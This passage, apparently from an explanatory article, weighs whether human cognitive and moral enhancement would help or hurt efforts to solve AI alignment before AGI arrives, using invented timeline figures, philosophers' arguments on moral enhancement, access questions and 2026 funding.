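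Theoretical work is especially hard to regulate. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its power supply, heat and chips, but a few people discussing a new algorithm are hard to find because they may need only ordinary computers. Enhancement would give the most help to this kind of AI research, which governments are least able to stop.

Benson-Tilsen also suspects that AI research benefits more from extra brainpower than alignment research does. AI researchers can test a new training method immediately and combine it with other people's methods. The most important alignment problems may not appear until AGI exists, so alignment researchers can learn less from experiments. New ideas in alignment often show why an approach can't work, and everyone in the field has to understand those results before choosing what to try next, which makes the work harder to divide among many people. Alignment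 may also depend more on patience, humility and good judgement, which a programme to raise IQ might not improve. He compares such a programme to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

Enhancement could start a race even before it worked. AI companies might hurry because they expected enhanced people to replace or stop them. A government that couldn't get a rival country's enhancement methods might try to build AGI first to avoid falling behind. The people most willing to try enhancement early might also be unusually reckless or hostile to rules, and might pass those attitudes on to their children.

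### When enhancement would help

Most of the disagreement is about how much enhancement would speed up work on AGI compared with work on alignment. Suppose that at today's pace, AGI would take another 20 years and alignment another 60. If enhanced people doubled the speed of both, AGI would take 10 years and alignment 30, so AGI would still come first, and there would be less time to prepare for it. For alignment to come first, enhancement would have to speed it up more than three times as much as AGI.

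The next table uses the same invented figures, counting from when the enhanced people start work.

| Situation | Years to AGI | Years to solve alignment |
|---|---|---|
| No ban and no enhancement | 20 | 60 |
| No ban, and enhancement doubles both speeds | 10 | 30 |
| A complete ban, and enhancement triples the speed of alignment | None while the ban holds | 20 |
| A ban that cuts AI research to a quarter of its speed, without enhancement | 80 | 60 |
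| The same ban, but enhancement doubles the speed of alignment and triples that of the remaining AI research | 27 | 30 |

Enhancement is clearly useful under a complete ban, because governments are more likely to maintain a ban for 20 years than for 60, but it could turn success into failure if the ban is only partial. The last row is plausible because a ban on large data centres would leave mostly theoretical research, which Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to speed up most.

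This is a bigger problem for him than for most people because he thinks AGI still needs many new ideas. If so, enhanced children would have time to grow up, but cleverer people would also bring AGI closer by supplying those ideas. If AGI needs few new ideas, enhancement would do less to speed it up, but would probably arrive too late to help.

The strongest reply is that alignment may be impossible for people alive today, however long they have. Without enhancement, humans would then never finish the work that takes 60 years in the example, and they would lose every race. Yudkowsky and Soares think something close to this. Anyone who agrees should accept somewhat faster AI research in return for a chance of success. Someone who thinks today's researchers could solve alignment with a few more decades should care much more about getting those decades.

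Smarter people also might not try to reduce the danger. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and pointed out that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. He concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic competence, by which he meant noticing what matters most and acting on it. Someone replied that this was probably their own most important remaining uncertainty about enhancement. But many of those 11 million may have thought about AI and decided that the danger is small, in which case the example shows disagreement rather than incompetence.

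The case for enhancement is much better with an effective ban on AI development than without one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and Benson-Tilsen's strongest objections are about a world where AI research continues.

### Should people become kinder first?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raised a different worry in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), about malicious people with nuclear or biological weapons rather than about AI. Science keeps making these weapons easier to produce, so small groups, and eventually individuals, may be able to kill enormous numbers of people. Cognitive enhancement could speed up the science and help more people use it. Persson and Savulescu concluded that this is a reason against enhancing intelligence unless humanity's moral character improves greatly too. They accepted that there are also reasons in favour, and did not try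 to decide which were stronger.

The risk grows with the number of people able to end civilization. Sotos calculates that if 3,000 biologists had that ability, the median time until one of them used it would be 231 years. If enhancement gave 300,000 people the same ability, the median would fall to 2.3 years. Moral enhancement would then have to make each of them 100 times less likely to use it just to restore the original risk.

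Benson-Tilsen agrees with Persson and Savulescu that doing harm is easier than doing good, but draws the opposite conclusion. Benson-Tilsen reasons that bad outcomes need few new ideas, so extra brainpower mostly helps people achieve good ones. That makes sense when the harmful technology is already easy to use. If it is still slightly too difficult for most people, enhancement could put it within their reach. Enhanced scientists would also produce better vaccines and detectors, but an attacker needs only one gap in those defences.

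Persson and Savulescu thought that drugs or genetic changes might one day strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, though probably not soon. If safe methods existed, they suggested, there would be strong reasons to make them compulsory, because the people who most needed them would be the least likely to volunteer. If 90% of people took a treatment that worked perfectly, but half of all potential mass murderers were among the 10% who refused, the treatment would only halve the danger.

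The philosopher John Harris objected in 2011 that moral enhancement of this kind threatens freedom, because there is no virtue in behaving well if one can't behave badly. He thought education and better reasoning were safer ways to improve people. Defenders reply that naturally kind people are no less free than cruel ones. Most people would probably also give up the freedom to release a plague if everyone else did.

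Others doubt it would work. In 2011 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that the hormone oxytocin, which researchers had linked to trust and generosity, made Dutch men favour their own group over outsiders. Many findings about oxytocin have since failed to replicate, but traits such as loyalty and empathy can still do harm when people apply them to only some of those affected, as slave owners who loved their own children did.

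Someone would also have to decide what counts as moral. A dictator might define virtue as obedience and treat dissidents for lacking it. Benson-Tilsen leaves kindness out of his definition of intelligence. He thinks it might be good if people could influence such traits in themselves, but he warns of coercion.

Waiting for moral enhancement also has risks. Elizabeth Fenton replied to Persson and Savulescu in 2010 that the science needed to make people morally better might depend on cognitive enhancement. If it does, the order they would prefer, moral enhancement before cognitive enhancement, may not be possible. Fenton also thought humanity was in more danger without enhancement than with it.

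### Open access or a chosen team

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a "crack team" of enhanced researchers, while Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be available to everyone. Each approach avoids some dangers of the other.

A small team would be easier to supervise than millions of enhanced people, and its members could agree not to work on AI capabilities. But they would be an elite with a secret or scarce advantage. Choosing altruistic people might not be enough, since power corrupted even honest leaders in experiments by Bendahan and colleagues. The team would also need a well-designed institution, which is a condition Yudkowsky and Soares set.

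Benson-Tilsen thinks wide access to enhancement would protect people better than restricted access. Most people don't want anyone to build dangerous AI, and societies usually restrain the minority who break shared rules. If only a few people had access to enhancement, that minority might get it and escape control, or the few might themselves start breaking the rules. If everyone had access, the majority would be smarter too. He also thinks restricting access would be largely unworkable and ethically fraught, especially for genetic methods that parents would also want for preventing disease.

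But access would be unequal at first. Suppose 1% of American families could afford a method that added 50 IQ points. About 3.6 million babies are born in a year, so 36,000 would be enhanced. If their families were otherwise average, half of them, or 18,000, would have an IQ above 150, compared with only about 1,500 of the other babies. Children from 1% of families would make up more than 90% of the people born that year with IQs above 150. Even if the method became free ten years later, the first enhanced children would start their careers ten years before those who got it for free.

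Enhanced people might gain a great deal of power without plotting to, by winning most of the top jobs in science, law and government just because they were better at them. Benson-Tilsen worries that an early group of enhanced people might become close-knit, share the same mistakes and stop criticising one another. Other people might trust the group too much, and so might its own members. If the members agreed that they could build AGI safely, they might persuade everyone else to let them try.

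Selecting a team is also harder if the enhancement is genetic, because parents and doctors would be choosing embryos, which can't show whether they are altruistic. A child whose parents wanted her to solve alignment might prefer other work, and it would be wrong to force her. The team would have to be selected 20 years later, from enhanced adults who wanted the work. The two proposals could then be combined, with wide access to enhancement and strict selection for the team. But the team would turn down many enhanced adults, and AI companies could hire them unless the ban held.

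Recruiters could choose which adults to enhance based on decades of past behavior, but no known method would make an adult much more intelligent.

### Who is paying for it in 2026

Very little money goes to enhancement as a protection against AI. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund backed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, held a grant round called Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment, which planned to give out $2 million to $4 million. Benson-Tilsen was one of several people who recommended projects, but he could not approve grants himself.

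He said he was mainly interested in methods that could make people geniuses, rather than ones that would raise intelligence slightly. He listed research on making eggs and sperm in the laboratory, handling individual chromosomes, and developing tests that could detect a real increase in intelligence. He was also open to work on keeping enhancement safe, widely accessible and free of fraud. He was sceptical of brain emulation, mainly because he considers it dangerous. People who work on these reproductive technologies could also meet at the Reproductive Frontiers Summit, due to take place in Berkeley in June.

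The sums are small for what supporters hope to achieve. A commenter in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* guessed that with $200 million to $1 billion, scientists might have a strong genetic method within five or ten years. The children would then still have to grow up. Even $4 million is only 2% of the lower figure, and 4% of what Yudkowsky wanted for a single year in 2002.

Much more money goes to companies developing related technology for other purposes. Neuralink, for example, announced in June 2025 that it had raised $650 million. Embryo-testing companies could make enhancement cheaper and more reliable, but the parents who pay for it have no obligation to steer their children toward alignment research.
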